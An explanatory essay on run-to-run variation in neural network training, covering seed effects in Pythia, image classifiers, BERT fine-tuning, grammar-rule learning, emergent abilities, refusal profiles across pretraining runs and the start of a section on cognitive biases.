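The case for agreement is stronger for predictions than for weights, because a model minimizes the expected loss only if its probabilities q equal the data's probabilities p. The proof that the excess loss, D(p‖q), is otherwise positive is short. For every positive number u, log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = q/p and averaging under p gives

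−D(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The sums run over the tokens that can occur. They reach zero only if q/p equals 1 for each of these tokens, whatever the model's weights are.

Real models only come close to the minimum, and two models with a small excess loss can differ from each other by several times that amount. Suppose a particular token comes next in exactly half of all cases. A model that gives it a probability of 60% and a model that gives it 40% each have an excess loss of 0.020, but the relative entropy between them is 0.081, about four times as large.

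### Language models converge, diverge and partly converge again

Researchers need many runs of the same recipe to find out how close real language models come to ending in the same place. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides fifty runs of Pythia, an open family of language models. It adds nine new runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differ only in their initial weights and in the composition of their batches. Each run took 143,000 gradient steps on a 300-billion-token collection of English documents.

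Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten seeds at each size. For every pair of models, they computed the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the two predicted distributions for the next token and averaged it over 4,662 positions in held-out text. A lower average means closer agreement, but the average did not fall steadily during training.

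Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token because their initial weights were random, and the average barely changed. From step 16 to step 256, the models rapidly became more alike as they learned how common each word is and predicted common words almost regardless of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they became less alike as they began to use the context. From about step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again, while also getting better at using text from much earlier in a passage, an improvement that other researchers have linked to the formation of a particular kind of circuit.

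The loss fell throughout, so in the third period the models were becoming less like each other while each was becoming more like the data. For example, a word might have a true probability of 90% in some context. Early on, two models that have learned only its overall frequency both give it 5%, so their predictions are identical and each has a loss of 2.70. Later, one gives it 80% and the other 50%. Their losses have fallen to 0.36 and 0.69, but the relative entropy between them has risen from zero to 0.19. Early agreement of this kind comes from a shared mistake, so it cannot show that the recipe will lead to one set of dispositions.

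Larger models drew together more and faster at the end of training, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had begun. Fehlauer and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they asked the models which of two sentences was grammatical. The trend suggests that commercial models may agree even more closely, but those models have far more than 410 million weights, and these experiments don't show how far the trend continues.

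Agreement was high when the next word was frequent and low when it was rare. On rare words, the models disagreed more at the end of training than at the start, even though their loss on those words had fallen almost continuously. They also disagreed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" or "she". A regression that included both frequency and word class supported both findings. An average over ordinary text therefore overstates agreement on the less predictable words that carry most of the information.

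### The same scores with different answers

van der Wal and colleagues compared the fifty runs on multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each run's κ with the original run of the same size peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. The early peak probably occurred, as before, because all the models at first chose the same wrong answers. Models this small don't know many of the answers, so guessing may account for part of the later disagreement.

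Accuracy was much more consistent across runs of the same size. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among the fifty runs, counting a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Both were among the ten largest models, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of them in their five seeds. It is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size, so their figures may understate the agreement between normal runs of the largest model.

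These two runs also test prediction of the first kind, from the state of a run partway through. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized each saved version of a model by statistics of its weights, such as their average size, and sorted the versions into five typical states. The two failing runs entered one of these states too early and missed a later transition, long before their scores fell. A regression on the complete record of states explained 99% of the variance in final scores among the largest models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only ten runs a regression that does little more than separate the two failures from the rest will score very high. When van der Wal and colleagues used only the first part of each record, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the training, for a reliable forecast.

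### Why a lucky seed stops being lucky

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) shows how overall scores can be stable while individual answers vary. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 different seeds at each of several training lengths. In the longest runs, which went through the training images 64 times, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

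To test whether the best runs had really produced better networks, Jordan divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the second, so a run's accuracy on one half barely predicted its accuracy on the other.

The explanation is that different runs make nearly independent mistakes. In one of Jordan's examples, 36.2% of networks correctly classified a certain image and 60.7% correctly classified another. If success on one had no bearing on success on the other, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%. If all errors were independent in this way, and εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, the variance in accuracy on n images would be

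(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the long training runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The excess variance is the part that would carry over to new images. Its standard deviation is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points (0.033 from Jordan's unrounded figures). He found almost the same value for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

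The scores converge only if the networks train for long enough. After only four passes through the images, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, so some of those networks were better than others. Even full training does not guarantee convergence. Jordan trained two versions of the language model BERT on a paraphrase task, 1,000 times each, and the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. The spread also rose when he tested image networks on pictures unlike their training data.

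In Lorenz's terms, Jordan's long training recipe is very nearly transitive for accuracy and intransitive for the label of a particular difficult image. A disposition could resemble either, depending on whether a model's responses to different situations vary together from run to run. Suppose that a developer tests models on 1,000 requests, and that each request meets with a refusal in 20% of runs. If the correlation between any two requests is ρ, the variance in a model's overall refusal rate is

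0.2 × 0.8 × (1 + 999ρ)/1,000.

The standard deviation of the refusal rate between runs is 1.3 percentage points when ρ = 0, as in Jordan's image classifiers, and 12.7 points when ρ = 0.1. Adding more requests to the test hardly reduces the larger figure. A low spread in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how much a disposition such as caution varies between runs, because such a disposition may affect a model's responses to many requests at once.

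### Do all networks follow one path?

Some researchers go further and claim that training follows much the same course whatever network it starts from. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations that differed in design, size, training method and random starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models.

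Mao and colleagues described each model by its predictions. A classifier gives ten probabilities for an image, and since these add up to one, nine are enough to determine them all. A model's predictions for the 50,000 training images are therefore a list of 450,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. They then looked for a map with far fewer dimensions that preserves the distances between these points. Three dimensions captured 76% of what they call stress, their measure of how well a map preserves those distances, and fifty captured 98%. Different starting weights and training methods had little effect on the path a network took during training. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, only faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels quickly joined this path when they began training on the correct ones.

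Part of this agreement follows from the set-up. Networks normally begin by giving all ten classes about equal probability, and successful training ends close to the correct labels, so both ends of the path are fixed in advance. Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks also share the middle of the path because they all learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. They could reproduce much of their map from four points, namely the two ends and an average of the models near each end.

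A later paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that the few dimensions come from the task, not from any lack of flexibility in the network. It uses simpler linear networks, whose training can be analysed exactly. The result would support comparing the data and objective to forcing, because they define the task. Mao and colleagues are less definite about the cause. In experiments with artificial data, the shared starting point also made the paths more alike.

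On test images the paths were less alike. Three dimensions captured 63% of the stress, and networks of different designs ended in noticeably different places. Networks of the same design made similar kinds of mistakes. This does not contradict Jordan's finding of independent errors, because an image can be difficult for every run while chance determines which runs get it wrong. A map that preserves the large distances between models can also leave out a difference that affects only a few images, and an unusual disposition may be such a difference. The weights showed no common path. Each additional random start added new directions, so a few dimensions explained less and less of the variation.

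### Do runs draw from fixed odds?

A recipe may also fix the probability of each outcome without fixing the outcome itself. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) defend a version of this idea in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the gradient step.) One could fill a network with random weights many times, without training it, and keep only the networks that make no mistakes on the training data. These networks would compute various functions, each with a certain frequency. Mingard and colleagues claim that ordinary training finds these functions with roughly the same frequencies.

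Write P(f) for the probability that random weights compute the function f, and P(S) for the probability that they compute any function that fits the training data S. For a function that fits the data, the predicted frequency is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

If only three functions fit the data, and random weights compute them with probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, then training should find the first in 98.9% of runs, the second in 1.0% and the third in 0.1%. In the real networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, these probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions tended to be simple and to make few errors on new data.

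They tested the claim on tasks with two possible labels, such as sorting film reviews, and trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. They counted how often training produced each function and compared the counts with estimates of P(f | S). The counts and estimates agreed well for several network designs and variants of gradient descent. The smaller differences that remained depended on settings such as batch size.

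The result is consistent with the extreme sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found. In the convection equations at r = 28, nobody can forecast the reversals far ahead, yet the long-run averages are fixed. Similarly, changing one weight may alter which function a run finds without changing the odds across many runs. If Mingard and colleagues are right, someone could calculate these odds from the network's design and the data, which would be a prediction of Lorenz's second kind because it wouldn't require following the order in which the network learns things.

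The evidence for the claim has limits. For most realistic networks nobody can compute P(f | S) directly, so Mingard and colleagues estimated it with a method that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They mention an earlier study that used another method on networks of finite width and found larger differences between trained networks and their theoretical counterparts. They also define a function narrowly, as the list of labels a network gives to a particular set of test examples, so two networks with the same list count as one function even if they would disagree about every other kind of input.

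## Why can the same data teach different rules in different runs?

If several functions fit the training data and training finds each with some probability, separate runs can end with different functions. This is harmless when the functions give the same outputs on every input that matters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where they don't. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The loss then doesn't favor any one of these models. The result depends on chance and on the procedure's inductive bias (its tendency to reach some solutions more readily than others).

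Their simplest example is an epidemic model with no neural network in it. Suppose that S of N people can still catch a disease and I people have it. If β is the rate of transmission and D the average number of days a person stays infectious, then

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

Early in the epidemic almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the number of cases grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But the infected share of the population at the peak is 1 − (1 + log βD)/βD, which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to early cases by gradient descent, the result depended on the starting value of D.

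Every run will share a fault that comes from a predictive pattern in the training data, so training again will not help. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer diagnosis model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, so any model that fitted those photographs well would use them. If a fault instead arises because the training procedure is underspecified, a second run may lack it.

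### Equal test scores, unequal behaviour elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If each run's errors had been independent from image to image, as they nearly were for Jordan's classifiers, the standard deviation on these 50,000 images could not have exceeded √(0.197 × 0.803/50,000), or 0.18 points. Some runs were therefore better at pixelated images in general, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably show which ones. The standard deviation also depended on the type of damage, and was only 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness instead.

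The team found similar variation in language models. They pretrained BERT five times, then trained each of the five models further (fine-tuned it) in 20 separate runs to judge how similar two sentences are. The judgements of all 100 resulting models correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so some relied on gender much more than others.

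McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a wider spread among models whose training differed less. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind.

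McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences that expose a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on examples like this ranged from 0 to 66.2% across runs and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. But when the first sentence was in the passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no run scored above 4%, so the runs almost always agreed on the wrong answer. Runs can therefore agree on out-of-distribution inputs without having learned the intended rule.

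McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and that training favors none of them over the others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that fits this explanation. Dividing the 100 models by whether they relied on the shortcut gave essentially the same two groups as dividing them by loss basin, so when a barrier of higher loss separated two of these models, they generally followed different rules.

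### Two rules for forming a question

These experiments used existing data, so nobody controlled how well the data separated one rule from another. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) controlled this by training small language models from scratch on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 words. In their main task, the model turns a statement into a question, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

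Two rules fit every question in the training data. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Qin and colleagues kept such questions for the out-of-distribution test, where a model scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear one.

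The last example is center-embedded, meaning that a clause ("who doesn't sing") stands between the subject and its verb. Center-embedded sentences would give the rule away if they appeared as training questions. They can appear in a second task, in which the model only has to repeat a statement. Qin and colleagues varied the statements in this copying task and left the questions unchanged. They trained 50 seeds on each mixture, and every run reached 100% on test questions of the same kind as the training questions. The out-of-distribution results were very different:

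| Statements in the copying task | Out-of-distribution result |
|---|---|
| None, or none with center embedding | No seed learned the hierarchical rule |
| 1% center-embedded | Runs consistently followed the linear rule |
| A more even mixture | Stable runs split between the two rules |
| All center-embedded | Most runs followed the hierarchical rule |

Without any center-embedded statements, the models did not learn the linear rule either. They scored about 25%, roughly what guessing would give.

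Many runs never settled on a rule, and their out-of-distribution accuracy rose and fell throughout training. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by total variation. They tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change from one test to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where Accₜ is the accuracy at test t and |T| is the number of tests. A run of 300,000 steps has about 150 tests. If accuracy rises from 0 to 100% without ever falling back, the total variation is 1/150, or 0.007. If it alternates between 40 and 60%, the total variation is 0.2, even though the accuracy never moves far.

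In every mixture, the stable runs finished near 0% or near 100%. The definition of "stable" doesn't guarantee this, because a run that stayed at 50% would also count. However, the two clusters are clear only when the unstable runs are left out, and unstable runs were more common in the mixtures where the rules competed. A developer using such a mixture would have to allow for a third possibility, a model that applies neither rule consistently.

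The variety of the statements mattered as well as their type. Qin and colleagues built training sets that each contained 50,000 center-embedded statements but used different numbers of sentence structures. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models memorized, applying the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. Between about five and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

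### Whether runs agree depends on the recipe

Qin and colleagues attribute these results to the kind of solution that is simplest for each data mixture. To repeat center-embedded sentences, a model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject, and it can use the same ability to form questions. In sentences without center embedding, nearby words usually supply what the model needs. Qin and colleagues argue that an earlier explanation, in which models prefer the hierarchical rule because it describes English more simply, does not account for why models learn the rule late or why only some runs learn it.

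The data therefore affect how much runs differ, as well as what they learn on average. In Lorenz's convection equations, increasing the heating from r = 20 to r = 28 changes the system from intransitive to transitive. Similarly, changing the proportion of center-embedded statements can make nearly all runs follow the same rule when they would otherwise divide between two. So a prediction of the second kind can be about the spread between runs as well as their average.

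The comparison is loose in one respect, because the fluid at r = 28 keeps reversing, whereas runs that agree on a rule have settled. The fluid looks more like the unstable runs, whose accuracy keeps swinging. A forecaster can average over the fluid's reversals, but a developer who stops an unstable run gets whichever behaviour the model has at that moment.

Two developers with the same data could see quite different amounts of variation between runs, because that variation also depends on the model and how it is trained. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) sorted the stages of training into typical states, as van der Wal and colleagues later did for Pythia. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier passed through the same states in the same order. Forty runs of a small model learning addition modulo 113 took several routes, and some learned the task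 thousands of passes through the data sooner than others. But when Hu and colleagues removed two standard stabilizing features from the image classifier, its runs began to vary too, and small changes to the training of the other models made them less sensitive to the seed.

### Sudden abilities from gradually changing odds

Runs that fall into clusters also make it harder to forecast how larger models will behave. Most test scores improve smoothly as models grow, but a few stay near zero and then jump at a certain size. Some researchers think these "emergent" abilities require a model of that size. Others attribute the jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a jump can also come from a gradual change in the probability that a run succeeds.

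Suppose that a successful run scores 90% on some test and a failed run scores zero, and that the probability of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The average score rises evenly, from 9 to 27, 45, 63 and 81%. A researcher who trains only one model of each size won't see these averages. In 57% of cases, the five scores will jump once from zero to 90% and stay there, and the researcher may conclude that the ability requires a model at least that large. In another 41%, a model will fail even though a smaller one succeeded.

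Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Size still set a minimum, since no run succeeded with a single layer, however wide, but some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did.

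Marking an answer wrong for a single bad digit can exaggerate small differences, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any one of its tokens, which changes continuously. The runs still formed two clusters, so strict scoring did not cause the clustering.

They also tested Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open family of language models. Repeating its pretraining would have cost too much, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with new random weights in each of 80 copies, then trained the copies further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the half-billion-weight model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster of copies scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 learned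 the format. The loss on the training text showed no clusters, so a developer watching only that loss would not have seen the split.

As with the Snowball Earth simulations, the average of such results may not describe any of the runs, and a poorly designed test can miss the clusters. Suppose half of the models trained with one recipe always follow a rule and half never do, while every model trained with a second recipe follows the rule in a random half of its answers. If a tester asks each of many models one question, both recipes give an average of 50% and a variance of 0.25. Asking each model two questions distinguishes the recipes, because a model's two answers always match under the first recipe but match only half the time under the second. A useful forecast for the first recipe would give the probability of each type of model and describe how each type behaves.

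### What a model learns at a random moment

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside models when an ability appears. They used fifty Pythia runs, ten of each size. In one test, the input is the digits from 1 to 9 followed by the digits from 1 to 8, and the model has to predict the 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs of each size learned it, but at different points in training. The larger models learned it earlier on average.

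In each run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. A language model contains many attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a head's attention pattern is how much weight it gives to each earlier token. These patterns changed at the same time as the probability. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one head concentrated its weight on the preceding token and another on the token to copy.

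To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Copying the patterns of 16 heads gave the earlier version most of the ability. They had chosen those heads because each raised the probability of the correct answer on the same prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. Still, the result indicates that the earlier version already had nearly everything else it needed.

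An artificial task suggests why the timing is random. The model saw 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each determined by three of the first 16. For each output, it had to find the right three positions among 560 possible combinations. The loss fell in sudden steps as the model found them, in an order that differed between seeds. When Baherwani and colleagues steered the attention heads towards the correct positions, the model learned the task almost at once. With 32 bits, it learned only the simplest versions within 10,000 steps.

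A difference between runs may therefore be temporary. If training had stopped earlier, the ten largest Pythia models would have given different answers about the repeated digits, but by the end they all gave the right one. The split between grammatical rules seems to last longer. Zhao and colleagues repeated that experiment with 80 seeds and trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues had. The runs still divided between the two rules, and a few followed the linear rule even when all the copied statements were center-embedded.

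### Do the results apply to large models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and the clearest evidence comes from artificial tasks. Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks at once. Data that fit two rules equally well are also easier to create in an artificial language than to find in real text. Ordinary English, for example, includes questions such as "Is the man who is tall happy?", which the linear rule gets wrong.

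The formula from singular learning theory, c log n − dn, shows roughly how much this matters. In an exact tie, d is zero, and no amount of similar data will break it. If one example in 100,000 distinguishes the rules, and the wrong rule adds 1 to the loss on that example, then d = 0.00001. With c = 5, the data outweigh the difference in complexity after about 8 million examples. Pretraining uses far more text than that, but a developer may fine-tune a model on only a few thousand examples. The objection is therefore stronger for common patterns in pretraining data than for rare situations or behaviour learned in post-training.

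McCoy and colleagues used natural sentences that nobody had designed to be ambiguous, and their runs still differed widely. But runs of pretrained models don't always fall into clusters. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image models to judge whether two objects are the same, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of objects. They compared two network designs, three kinds of pretraining and four training sets, with five seeds for each combination. Only two of the 24 combinations, the two that generalized best, gave bimodal results, with most seeds doing very well and one or two doing much worse. With only five seeds per combination, a rarer cluster in the other 22 could easily have gone undetected.

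The Pythia results answer part of the objection, because those models learned from ordinary documents and each run started from new random weights. They show that chance can determine whether a small model acquires a simple ability and when a larger model acquires it. They also suggest that runs differ less as models grow, although Baherwani and colleagues studied only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights.

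Assuming the same of dispositions would be risky. Real text often repeats itself, so learning to continue a repeated sequence lowers the loss in every run. But when two rules fit the training data equally well, the training loss doesn't favour either. In the grammar experiment of Zhao and colleagues, models with three layers all scored around 70% on the questions that distinguished the two rules. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models applied their rules more consistently, but which rule they applied varied more between runs.

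## How much do refusal, bias and misalignment vary between runs?

Grammar rules are easy to study because a model either follows one or does not, but developers care more about refusal. Chang and colleagues measured how refusal varies across 150 language models, each with a billion weights. They took three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes from DataDecide, a public collection of such runs. The runs of one recipe used the same 100 billion tokens and differed only in their seed. Chang and colleagues then made two versions of each pretrained model that differed only in the order of the post-training examples, which gave 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

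Each model then responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests, and an automatic judge labelled every response as a refusal or not. A model's refusal profile is the list of its non-refusal rates, one for each request. Two models can have the same average rate and still refuse different requests, so we need to look at the average and the profile separately.

### Which requests a model refuses

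Chang and colleagues compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 when two models' rates rise and fall together from request to request. The correlation is unaffected by the overall level, so two profiles still correlate perfectly if one model refuses every request 10 percentage points less often than the other.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would correlate below 1. To correct for this, let T be the variance of a model's true rates across requests and N the variance added by sampling. The model's reliability is

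ρ = T/(T + N).

Sampling errors in two models, a and b, are independent, so they increase both variances but leave the covariance between the models unchanged. This multiplies the correlation by √(ρₐρ_b), which makes the observed correlation r too low. Dividing r by this factor gives the corrected correlation.

A model's reliability can be estimated by splitting its 20 responses into two sets of ten and correlating the two profiles. A profile based on ten responses has twice the sampling variance of one based on 20, so this correlation, h, estimates T/(T + 2N), and 2h/(1 + h) recovers T/(T + N). If h is 0.8 for both models, each has a reliability of 0.889, and an observed correlation of 0.64 between them becomes 0.72 after correction.

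| What two models have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The data recipe and the pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The three values came in this order in all 25 recipes. If each model's rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across requests, two models differ on a typical request by 30 × √(2(1 − r)) points, after we remove any difference in their averages. That is about 5 points if they share a pretraining run, 18 if they share only a recipe, and 20 if they share neither. Changing only the pretraining run therefore produces nearly as much disagreement as changing both the run and the recipe.

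A profile is distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run behind a model. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and compared its profile with those of the models with the other post-training seed. The most similar profile came from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases. With only 50 randomly chosen requests, they still found the correct run 98% of the time. When they tried to identify the recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run, they succeeded in 24 of 50 cases, compared with the two expected from guessing.

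### How often a model refuses

The data matter more for the average rate. In the split given earlier, the recipe accounts for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The last two shares also have wide intervals, 16 to 59% for the pretraining run and 11 to 37% for the seed.

We can split the profiles in a similar way if we treat each one as a sum of independent parts. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common. About 78% of the variance is common to all the models, 3% comes from the recipe, 17% from the pretraining run and 2% from the post-training seed. Of the variance that differs between models, the recipe accounts for about 14% (the forced share) and the pretraining run for more than three quarters. The forced share of the average rate is about 49%. These estimates are rough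 because the parts may interact.

The post-training seed hardly changes the profile but accounts for almost a fifth of the variance in the average. This could happen if a different order of examples makes a model slightly more or less likely to refuse overall, without changing which requests it refuses more often than others.

Predictions of the second kind are therefore more promising for how often a model refuses than for which requests it refuses. A developer who has measured a training recipe's average over several runs has some basis for predicting the next run's average. It is harder to predict which requests the next model will fail on, even if the data stays the same.

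### Repeating a run from its own seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether reusing a seed reproduces a model's profile by pretraining one of the 75 base models twice more from its original seed. Each rerun had the same initial weights and data order, but differences in hardware, software and rounding remained.

After post-training, the profiles of the original and its two same-seed reruns had pairwise correlations of 0.839, 0.842 and 0.851, an average of 0.844. The correlation was 0.814 between runs of this recipe with different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a run. Using the same seed therefore raised the correlation by only about 18% of the difference between those two figures.

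Even this small advantage may not come from the seed. The first rerun correlated at 0.827 and 0.829 with models from the recipe's two other seeds, almost as highly as with the original. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, runs with the same seed agreed less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851). Chang and colleagues repeated only one seed of one recipe, so they can't tell how much these differences would vary with other seeds or recipes.

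In a shorter test with three runs from one seed, nearly every block of weights differed after the first step, by a few parts in a million. By step 100, the difference was about 2% of the size of the weights. At the end of the first full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's and those of a run with another seed. Kwok and colleagues had found that changes smaller than rounding noise can make small image classifiers diverge in this way, and here rounding was enough to make language models' refusals differ as well.

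Chang and colleagues also trained one run with the original's initial weights but a different data order, and another with the original's data order but different initial weights. Pairs with the same initial weights and pairs with the same data order both correlated at 0.822, and pairs with neither in common correlated at 0.823. Sharing either part of the nominal starting state therefore made no detectable difference.

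In Lorenz's terms, knowing this starting state barely helps with a prediction of the first kind across all of pretraining, but the weights at the end of pretraining help a great deal, because two post-training runs from them give almost the same profile. Most of the randomness that affects the profile has occurred by then, which agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks are more stable.

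### How far the refusal result reaches

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of requests that one model refused least often and tested other models on them. A model from another run of the same recipe complied with these requests about 93% as often as the first model, and a model from another recipe about 92% as often. We can therefore learn a lot about one run's weaknesses by testing another.

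Much of the agreement exists because some requests are harder than others for every model. In 1,212 of the requests, the same components recur in different combinations, so Chang and colleagues could estimate each component's average effect on a model's rate and subtract it. The gap in correlation between models that share a run and models that share only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so the remaining variation is much more specific to the run.

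The 25 recipes differ in their sources, filters and methods of removing duplicates, but all are general-purpose text collections. A corpus chosen to teach or discourage refusal might change the profile far more than these did, so the result is evidence only about choosing among ordinary corpora.

The models also had the same post-training data. Much of the 78% that they all had in common may come from the safety examples in that data, so the result doesn't show that data hardly affect which requests a model refuses. Changing the safety examples hardly changed the effect of the pretraining run, though. When Chang and colleagues replaced them for one recipe, sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models with the original examples.

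The automatic judge made many mistakes. An audit of its labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Such errors could make two very similar models look more alike, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. Their labels gave a difference of 0.156 between the two kinds of pair, before any correction for noise, and the judge's labels gave 0.203 on the same responses. The difference is therefore not a product of the judge's errors, though they may have exaggerated it.

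Model size is the largest remaining uncertainty. For one recipe, sharing a pretraining run added 0.204 to the correlation at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. These values show no clear trend, and commercial models are much larger. Developers of commercial models also use reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and this feedback could make runs differ more.

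### Cognitive biases follow the pretrained model

Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, but models also pick up dispositions that nobody intended. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To measure it, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, both with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias.

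Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two sets of instructions and answers. They trained each model separately on its usual set and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. Models trained on the same set should have similar biases if the biases came from the instruction data, while changing the set should make little difference if they came from the pretrained model.

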